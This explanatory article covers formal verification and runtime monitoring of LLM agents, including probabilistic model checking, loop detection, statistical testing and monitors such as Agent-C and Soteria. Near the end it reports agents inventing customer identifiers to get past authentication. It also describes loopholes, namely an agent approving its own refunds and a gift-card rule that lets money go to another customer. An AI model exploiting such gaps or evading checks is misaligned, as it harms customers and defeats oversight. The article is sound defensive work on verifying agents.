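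Suppose the five most likely tokens have probabilities of 0.55, 0.25, 0.12, 0.02 and 0.01. With α = 0.9 and k = 5, LLMCHECKER keeps the first three, which add up to 0.92. With k = 2, it keeps only the first two, which add up to 0.80. The remaining probability goes to a terminal state, which the process never leaves.

The result is a discrete-time Markov chain, a set of states with fixed probabilities of moving between them. Each state represents one partial text, and the probabilities of leaving it add up to 1. A program also gives each text a numerical score, for example for sentiment or for whether it leans towards male or female terms.

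Users write specifications in probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), a temporal logic with probabilities. P(F φ) is the probability that a run eventually reaches a state where φ is true, and P(G φ) is the probability that φ is true in every state of the run. A specification might require P(F φ) to be below 0.01. LLMCHECKER checks these specifications with Storm, a probabilistic model checker.

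For the shop's acknowledgement, α = 0.9 keeps "Thanks" and "Refund" as first tokens and sends the remaining 0.1 to a terminal state. Storm then calculates a probability of 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4 that the text contains "refund". The true probability is between 0.4 and 0.5, because the terminal state replaces every reply that starts with "Hello". BEAVER's bounds of 0.5 to 0.6 for obeying the rule give the same range.

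LLMCHECKER reports only the 0.4. If φ describes a violation and the terminal states don't count as violations, P(F φ) is a lower bound on the true probability within L tokens. Users who want to show that a model is safe need an upper bound. They could get one from the same chain by using Storm to compute the probability of reaching either a violation or a terminal state.

The omitted probability can be large. Gross and colleagues used α = 0.8, k = 15 and five tokens in their tests of gender bias. If every step keeps just 80% of the probability, five steps keep 0.8^5, or about 33%, and the k limit can reduce this further. In their tests of reading quality, they used α = 0.6 and ten tokens, which may keep as little as 0.6%.

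Given the opening "The player won because", Mistral-7B produced male-leaning text with a probability of 3.65% and female-leaning text with a probability of 0.30%. These figures are exact for the part of the tree that LLMCHECKER kept. But if the other 67% of the probability went to terminal states, the true figure for male-leaning text could be anywhere from 3.65% to about 71%. Gemma-7B scored zero for both, but only because it produced no useful text from this opening.

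Even with these limits, the problem can be large. With k = 15 and five tokens, the chain can contain up to 813,616 texts, including the opening. For the male-leaning query, Mistral-7B's five-token chain had 255,085 states. Encoding it took 23,023 seconds, and building and checking the model took another 25,020, for a total of more than 13 hours.

Tighter limits greatly reduce the computation needed. In a copyright test, two Gemma models received the first words of the novel *Lolita* and were allowed five tokens with k = 5. The chains had about 1,800 states, and each test took less than three minutes. The probability of closely matching the original text was 0.33 for the 7B model and 0.06 for the 2B model.

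Gross and colleagues also measured what a lower k leaves out. For two tokens generated by Gemma-2B with α = 0.9, raising k from 9 to 32,000 increased the number of states from 499 to 9,637, but the probability of male-leaning text rose only from 0.004 to 0.005. This suggests that a small k can give a good approximation for very short texts, though the omitted probability grows with each token.

### Agents without memory

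Storm can also check an agent that makes many calls, as long as each decision depends only on the current state. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) represents the agent's surroundings as a Markov decision process. This is a Markov chain in which the agent picks an action in each state, and the action determines the probabilities of the next states. A rule for picking actions is called a policy, and it is memoryless if it ignores how the agent reached its current state.

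The tool first turns the initial state into a prompt for the LLM. A parser reads an action from the LLM's reply, and if the reply contains no valid action, the parser uses a default or raises an error. The tool then adds only the states that this action can lead to, and repeats the process for each new state until there are none left. Because each state has one fixed action, the result is a Markov chain that Storm can check.

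One of the environments, Frozen Lake, is a 4 × 4 grid with four holes and a goal in the bottom right corner. The ice is slippery, so the agent moves in its chosen direction only about a third of the time and otherwise slips to one side or the other, with equal probability. Suppose the LLM chooses "right" in the cell just left of the goal. The agent then reaches the goal, slips up to the cell above, or slips down against the border and stays where it is, each with probability 1/3. Let g be the chance of eventually reaching the goal from this cell, and h the chance from the cell above. Then

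g = 1/3 + h/3 + g/3, so g = (1 + h)/2.

Each reachable cell gives one equation of this kind, and solving them together gives the probability of success from the start.

The method is feasible because a memoryless agent gets the same prompt whenever it reaches the same cell. The run ends at the goal or in a hole, so only 11 cells require a decision, and 11 model calls are enough to determine everything the agent will do. The verifier can also merge all histories that lead to the same cell without losing information. If the agent could see its earlier positions, it might act differently after every history. With three possible outcomes per move, there could be up to 3^20, or about 3.5 billion, histories after 20 moves.

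In the other environments, a taxi must not run out of fuel and a trader in a simplified stock market must not go bankrupt. Gross and colleagues tested open-weight models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek families that run on a local machine. The models generally did worse than policies trained for these tasks by deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error. Frontier models would probably do better, but to be verified this way they would still have to give the same answer to the same prompt every time.

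The researchers made the answers repeatable by fixing the random seed. A proof therefore covers the model only with that seed, and the model may choose different actions if it samples freely. The tool might be able to include the model's random choices in the Markov chain if it had token probabilities, but the software that ran the models didn't provide them.

Most agents include the conversation so far in each prompt, so they aren't memoryless. The shop could build a memoryless agent by having the code write each prompt from a record of the six answers, each marked yes, no or unknown. That gives 3^6 = 729 possible prompts, which a verifier could easily go through one by one. But if the prompt also contains the customer's message, there are up to 729 prompts for every possible message, and the verifier can't list all the messages.

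### What these methods can't check

BEAVER and LLMCHECKER both need token probabilities. Wadhwa and colleagues note that this excludes models behind services that return only text, or that add noise to the probabilities. Companies that control the model's output often have the simpler option of blocking any token that would break a prefix-closed rule, which makes the violation impossible. Bounds are still useful for comparing models, or for estimating how often blocking would be needed.

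Each bound also applies to only one prompt. In LLMCHECKER's tests, replacing "player" in the opening text with "athlete" or "champ" gave much higher probabilities of male-leaning text than replacing it with "contestant" or "jock". A bound for one customer's message may therefore not hold for a close paraphrase. At 18.8 seconds per prompt, BEAVER would need about 52 hours to check one day's 10,000 messages, and the next day's messages would be different. The shop could check a random sample instead, but then its claim about future messages would again be statistical.

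For the shop's yes/no questions, the tree is so shallow that one forward pass is often enough. That pass gives the exact probability that the next token for that message is "yes", "no" or something else. Combining these probabilities across several calls requires the same care as combining contracts that hold only most of the time.

The most restrictive requirement is that a program must be able to judge the rule on a prefix. The rule "the summary is faithful to the customer's message" doesn't meet this requirement. If a customer first asked for a refund but now wants an exchange, a summary that begins "The customer wants a refund" is wrong so far, but it could continue "in her first message, but would now prefer an exchange". The rule isn't prefix-closed, because a continuation can repair the fault.

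Converting the rule doesn't help, since a later correction can fix almost any beginning. A summary can also be unfaithful by leaving something out, which the verifier can't detect until the summary ends. So BEAVER would have to keep nearly every prefix and check each finished summary separately.

BEAVER would also need a program that decides whether a finished summary is faithful, and no reliable one exists. Another language model could act as the judge, but the bounds would then describe the judge's verdicts. If the judge overlooked an omission, BEAVER would count the bad summary as good. LLMCHECKER's sentiment tests have the same limitation because their scores come from a trained model.

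The shop can still verify narrower rules that a program can check, such as "every order number in the summary also appears in the customer's message". Once the summary contains a complete order number that isn't in the message, later text can't remove it, so the verifier can drop every continuation.

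## Loops, long tasks and what can still be guaranteed

Suppose the shop replaces its fixed pipeline with an agent that has ten tools, such as looking up an order, asking a supervisor for approval and sending a refund. If the agent may take 50 steps per customer, there are 10^50 possible sequences of tool calls. Real agents now work on long tasks. METR, a research organization that measures AI capabilities, defines a model's time horizon as how long a skilled person would need for tasks the model completes about half the time. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) puts the horizon of an early Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, though METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Hours don't convert directly into actions, but Dantas and colleagues put open-ended work such as software engineering at 50 to more than 500 actions.

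### When a long task has few states

Suppose the rules the shop wants to prove depend on a total of 12 yes/no facts, such as whether the agent has confirmed the customer's identity and whether a supervisor has approved a refund. These facts have 2^12 = 4,096 combinations, and the verifier can merge all histories that lead to the same combination. If each of the ten tools can succeed or fail, the verifier has at most 4,096 × 10 × 2 = 81,920 transitions to check. At a millisecond each, the check takes at most about 82 seconds, whether the agent takes 50 steps or 5,000.

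This reduction works only if the rules depend solely on the recorded facts and the verifier can work out how each tool call changes those facts. Code outside the language model must also keep the record and refuse forbidden calls, such as a refund without approval. In the formal model, the agent can then call any tool at any time, so the proof holds whatever the agent reads, remembers or plans.

Even when an agent plans as it goes, the shop can check the code that permits or blocks each call before the agent runs. Dantas and colleagues call verification before execution "structurally inapplicable" to such agents, which is true of checking the plan, because it doesn't exist yet.

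The reduction fails when a rule depends on free text. To check "never refund more than the agent promised the customer", a verifier would have to account for what the agent wrote. The shop can avoid this by making the agent enter the promised amount in a separate field. The code can then compare the refund with that amount and record a single yes/no fact.

Verification is harder when safety depends on the agent using its memory properly. Suppose no code checks for approval, and the shop relies on the agent to remember that a supervisor refused a refund. A formal model that allows any call will include runs where the agent sends the refund anyway. To exclude those runs, the verifier would have to model how the agent responds to its history, and could then no longer merge histories with the same 12 facts.

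The number of facts can also grow with the size of the task. If 12 true-or-false facts apply to each order, two orders give 2^24 = 16,777,216 combinations, and five give more than 10^18. To check a rule about individual orders, the verifier can follow one arbitrary order and allow anything to happen to the others. This doesn't work for a limit on a customer's total refunds, which depends on all of the customer's orders.

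### What the 2026 review found on scale

None of the 38 studies that Dantas and colleagues reviewed shows model checking on realistically long tasks. The verified systems handle 5 to 30 actions, but according to the review, tasks from SWE-bench, a software engineering benchmark, take more than 100, and autonomous research takes more than 500. The review may have missed some work. One person did the original screening, and when three of the researchers later screened the results of a repeated search, they found ten eligible papers that the first search should have included.

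The review also compares the cost of different methods. The table below puts its main entries in plain terms.

| Method | Cost for one agent | Cost of adding agents | Reported scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runtime monitor (AgentSpec) | Constant per action | Not evaluated | Milliseconds per rule |
| Temporal-logic check of a plan | Proportional to the number of states, exponential in the rule's length | Does not apply | 5 to 30 actions |
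| Joint check of several agents | Polynomial in the number of states | PSPACE-complete | None in the review |
| What a group of agents can force, if all see everything | Polynomial | Polynomial | None in the review |
| What a group can force, if each sees only part | Undecidable | Undecidable | None |
| Workflow graph combined with an automaton (*Agentproof*) | Graph size × automaton size | Not covered | 5,000 nodes in under a second |

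Several of these resource requirements depend on the number of states, which need not grow with the length of the plan. Dantas and colleagues say that it grows exponentially, and that an open-ended agent has about 100,000 choices at each step, one for each token in its vocabulary. Both claims are true of a formal model that records everything the agent writes, but neither is true of the 4,096-state model, which treats texts as equivalent if they lead to the same facts.

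The review assumes that verifying several agents requires reasoning about their joint execution. Contracts can avoid this when each agent's guarantee is strong enough for the others to rely on. In the worst case, though, a property depends on so many details of every agent that the contracts would be as complex as the joint system.

The next premise is that composing agents makes the problem PSPACE-complete, which the review calls strictly harder than the polynomial-time check for one agent. Most researchers expect PSPACE-complete problems to be strictly harder, but nobody has proved it. The comparison also measures size differently in the two cases, using the number of states for one agent but the size of the separate descriptions for several. Two agents with 1,000 states each have at most a million joint states, which a model checker can handle. Twenty such agents can have up to 10^60,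 but one agent that tracks 200 yes/no facts can have about as many. The exponential growth comes from combining many independent parts, whether they belong to one agent or to twenty.

The last premise concerns what a group of agents can force, whatever the others do. Such questions need a special logic called ATL, and checking it is undecidable if agents see only part of the state and remember everything they have seen. Dantas and colleagues consider this the realistic case because agents can't observe each other's reasoning. But most safety rules don't involve strategy. A verifier can check whether any run breaks the rule, and if none does, no group of colluding agents can break it either. The undecidability result also assumes unlimited memory, while a language model can read only a limited amount of text at once.

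Combining agents makes verification exponentially harder, but undecidability is seldom an obstacle. Both multi-agent studies in the review, including the manufacturing study, avoid questions of strategy by checking a single combined automaton.

### Loops that only the model can end

A loop has no fixed number of paths if the model decides when to leave it. In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched for such loops in real software. They define an infinite agentic loop as a feedback path that can keep triggering model calls, tool calls or other agents without an effective limit.

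Their tool, IAL-Scan, reads a project's code without running it. It translates code written for eight agent frameworks into a common list of loops, model calls, stored data and limits. It then builds a graph from this list, including links the framework creates, such as a tool result going back to the model. Finally, it looks for cycles in the graph that repeat a costly call or keep adding to stored data, and checks whether a limit covers the whole cycle. For example, a limit of ten turns on one agent doesn't bound an outer loop that restarts the agent each time an evaluator rejects its work.

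One of the loops, in a project called bisheng, calls the model again whenever its reply contains a web search request, and adds each reply to the messages sent in the next call. The loop ends when a reply contains no search request, but nothing guarantees that this will happen.

Hou and colleagues scanned 6,549 repositories, containing 33.4 million lines of Python, for loops that lack a firm limit. Their analysis produced 340 candidates, a language model filtered these down to 74, and manual review confirmed 68 in 47 projects. The most common types were retries (17), repeated tool calls (16) and conversations between agents (14). The reviewers confirmed the missing limits by reading code, and did not establish that any of the loops had run out of control in practice. The 47 projects are 0.7% of those scanned, but this is a poor estimate of how common the problem is, because the tool can miss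 loops and the study excluded agents that make no progress for reasons the code doesn't reveal.

The loop may not end soon, because the model's replies are rarely independent. If each reply had an independent 50% chance of ending the loop, fewer than one run in a million would continue past 20 rounds. But in LiteRAG, another project in the study, the code requests a new plan whenever it can't read the last one, so whatever made the first plan unreadable may make the next one unreadable too.

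A counter in the code can limit how many rounds a loop runs. LangChain and the OpenAI Agents SDK already offer settings for this. If the model makes one yes/no decision to continue after each round, a loop limited to 20 rounds has only 21 paths: one for each round after which the model can stop, and one where the model decides to continue after round 20 but the limit ends the loop. The verifier must check that last path too, because the limit may stop the agent after it sends a refund but before it records it.

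### What a proof up to n steps leaves open

Bounded model checking misses any violation that needs more steps than it covers. Suppose the shop's agent can send credits of €10, and the specification forbids giving any customer more than €250. If the code doesn't track the total, the 26th credit to the same customer breaks the rule, but a check that covers only 20 credits finds no violation because they add up to €200.

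The shop can make the proof complete by having the code stop after 20 credits. If the agent needs to run for longer, the proof can still be complete if the state space is small. The shortest route to a violation never visits the same state twice, because the steps between the two visits could be cut. In a model with 4,096 states, any possible violation can be reached within 4,095 steps, so a check to that depth covers runs of every length.

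Induction works even when the number of states is unlimited. Suppose the code rejects any credit that would take the total above €250. The total starts at zero, and if it is at most €250 before a round, it is still at most €250 afterwards. The total therefore stays within the limit after any number of rounds.

None of these proofs shows that the agent finishes its task. An agent could search the order database forever without exceeding the credit limit. A limit on rounds would stop it, but the customer might still have no answer.

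### Sampling whole runs

If the formal model would be too large, the shop can instead run the complete agent many times and evaluate each run. This approach, called statistical model checking, requires the runs to be independent but needs no access to the system's internals. Blando, Guerrazzi and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Towards Agentic Agent-based Models*. Their tool resets the system with a new random seed before every run. They used it to compare a simulation of neighborhood segregation with a version in which a language model made one resident's decisions. They found no statistical difference in the share of satisfied residents, but the version with the language model ran much more slowly.

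For a safety rule, the shop counts violations, as in the earlier 300-run test. Since 0.999^2,995 is just under 5%, 2,995 independent clean runs show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.1%. The calculation is the same whether the agent has 64 possible paths or 10^50. At ten minutes per run, the test takes almost 21 days on one copy of the agent, or about five hours on 100 copies.

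As with the 300-run test, the result applies only to the distribution the shop tested. It doesn't protect against a customer who finds one message that produces an improper refund and sends it every day.

If an agent keeps notes between customers, one run can affect the next. Resetting its memory before each test makes the runs independent, but the result then applies to an agent with no notes. The shop would have to start each test with memory sampled from real use. If the shop changes the agent after a failed test, it also has to start counting tests again from zero.

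### Checking each call as it happens

A runtime monitor avoids path explosion because it follows only the current run. If an agent makes 50 tool calls, the monitor performs 50 checks, however many other sequences the agent could have chosen. It can also handle plans that the agent writes during the run.

The shop no longer knows before deployment whether the agent can complete its tasks under the rules, or how often the monitor will stop it. For example, the agent might cancel an order, which the rules allow, and then try to send a replacement. The monitor would block the replacement because the order is no longer active, but the cancellation would already have happened.

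Rules that require a later action are also difficult to enforce. Suppose the agent must record every refund before the run ends. The monitor can't block the refund, because the record may still follow. If the run ends without a record, the monitor can report the violation but can't recover the money.

When agents run at the same time, a monitor may lack information about what the others have done. *Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows* (Bollig, 2026) gives the example of an agent that merges a software change if the tests have passed. A later test fails, but the message reporting this is still on its way, so the monitor allows the merge. Bollig defines rules in terms of the information that has reached the agent making the decision, and proves that the monitor evaluates them correctly. This guarantees that the agent never ignores a failure whose report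 has reached it, but not that every test has passed.

The monitor's table of yes/no values grows with the number of agents multiplied by the number of parts in the rules, not with the number of interleavings. With five agents and 20 parts, each agent stores about 100 values. Each agent also stores selected data and event counters, and the counters keep growing throughout the run.

A monitor can regain some ability to predict violations by learning from past runs. Dantas and colleagues describe ProbGuard, which builds a Markov chain from recorded behavior and estimates the risk of a future violation. In driving tests, it gave warnings up to 15.84 seconds ahead without false alarms. With household agents, it reduced unsafe behavior by 65.37%, and the agents still completed 80.4% of their tasks. ProbGuard needs recordings of similar work, and its warnings are estimates.

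### Agent-C, ContrAgent and Soteria

These three systems all check an agent's calls against rules about the order of events, but in different ways. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C. One of its rules lets an agent read an order only after identifying the customer and confirming that the order is theirs. For each proposed call, an SMT solver checks whether adding it to the history would break a rule. If it would, Agent-C has the model generate a different call. With open-weight models it can go back and change a single argument, while with closed models it asks for a new call.

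*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) presents ContrAgent, which compiles each rule into a finite automaton before the run. Tool calls can contain unlimited text and numbers, so the monitor first reduces each call to yes/no answers, such as whether the amount is within the limit. Twelve answers give at most 4,096 possible inputs to the automaton at each step. Counters and stored values stay outside the automaton. A monitor can let a counter grow as needed, but a verifier working before deployment would have to include the counter's possible values in the state.

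Each ContrAgent rule is an assume-guarantee contract. If the service that authorizes refunds returns invalid data, the monitor reports a broken assumption rather than a violation by the agent. The same automaton can also check recorded runs.

As described earlier, Soteria checks the agent's plan before the run starts. If repeated repairs fail, the agent works from the best partially verified plan. A monitor also checks every call during the run, since the agent may depart from its plan. When the monitor blocks a call, the agent sees the plan's remaining steps and can choose another route.

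| | Agent-C | ContrAgent | Soteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the run | No plan check | Checks the rules for conflicts | Checks the plan against the rules |
| At each call | Solver query over the history | One automaton step per rule | Checks the history plus the new call |
| After a block | Model generates another call | Call does not run | Agent consults the plan |
| Tests | Retail and airline tasks | Four benchmarks | 207 tasks, three benchmarks, four models |
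| Compliance | 100% | Competitive with judge models, classifiers and other guardrails | 100%, against at most 93% for other methods |
| Task success | GPT-5: 66.1% to 70.6%; Claude Sonnet 4.5: 71.8% to 75.2% | No comparable figure | 1.7 times the best other method, on average |

A monitor that blocks every call that breaks its formulas will always comply with them perfectly, even if the agent never completes a task, so task success is more informative than the 100% compliance figures. On the retail tasks, Qwen3-32B completed 25.5% without a monitor, 9.6% with a language model judging its actions, 37.4% with AgentSpec and 53.3% with Agent-C. He and colleagues report gains of 4.7 to 43.9 percentage points for Soteria over the best other method. The three systems were evaluated on different tests, so these results don't show which is best.

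Compliance also depends on whether the formulas match the policy. One of Agent-C's policies allows refunds only to the original payment method or to an existing gift card the customer owns, but its formula accepts any payment method whose name contains "gift_card". Unless the refund tool makes its own check, the agent could send money to someone else's gift card and still satisfy the formula. A clause-by-clause comparison with the written policy, which He and colleagues do for Soteria's rules, could catch this kind of mistake.

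### Safe actions and unfinished tasks

Blocking unsafe actions can leave an agent unable to do much useful work. Sah, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) measured this in *The Verifier Tax*, as reported by Dantas and colleagues, using τ-bench, a benchmark of customer service tasks with written policies that was also used to test Agent-C. The researchers added a system that blocks unsafe actions to two open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B. It stopped up to 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly.

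The main cause was that agents invented customer identifiers to get past authentication. The system blocked these attempts too, and the agents invented more until they were stuck. Dantas and colleagues suggest checking identifiers against a list of real customers. This would stop invented identifiers, but an agent could still use another customer's real one. Agent-C has a stronger rule, which requires the order to belong to the identified customer.

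The review gives the 5% figure its lowest certainty rating, "Very Low", which means the true value is likely to differ substantially. The finding comes from a single study in one narrow domain, without confidence intervals, and nobody has replicated it. Both models are also fairly small, so they may have performed poorly on the tasks even without blocking.

Agent-C's results suggest that the problem is not inevitable. Kamath and colleagues count a task as successful only if the agent completes it and follows the policy, which is close to the other study's measure. With Agent-C, Qwen3-32B succeeded on more than half of the retail tasks. The two studies used different models and rules, but another plausible reason for the better result is that Agent-C steers the model towards a permitted call.

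Dantas and colleagues suggest another possible explanation for the failures, though no study in their review has tested it. Models may rarely be blocked in training, so each block could put them in an unfamiliar situation where they make more mistakes. In the worst case, the number of mistakes then grows with the square of the task's length, so a task five times as long could have 25 times as many.

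### Questions to ask about a claim of "verified"

Suppose a company tells the shop that its refund agent is "formally verified never to send a refund without approval". As the gift card example shows, the shop should first read the formal rule. It should then ask four questions.

The shop needs to know what the formal model includes. If "approval" means that a database field is set to yes, the shop should ask who can write to that field. An agent with write access could approve its own refunds, and the proof would still hold. The formal model should also include unreadable replies, retries and anything that runs in parallel. If the claim depends on how a particular language model behaves, the company should name the version.

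The company should be able to list every axiom it assumes and say whether it built in, checked or measured each one. It should also be able to show a run that satisfies all of them and includes an approved refund.

A proof may hold only within a bound, such as 20 steps, two agents or one order. The shop should ask whether the code enforces that bound and what happens when a run reaches it. A claim stated as a probability should include the number of runs and the confidence level.

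The claim may cover every possible input message, a sample of past messages or a single prompt. A sample isn't enough for a refund agent, because some customers will deliberately look for messages that make it fail.

If the company has good answers, it could replace its slogan with a more precise claim: "In version 3.2, no run sends a refund unless a supervisor's account has approved it, whatever the customer or the language model writes, provided that the agent cannot log in as a supervisor." The shop can then check that condition itself by reviewing who has access to the supervisors' accounts.
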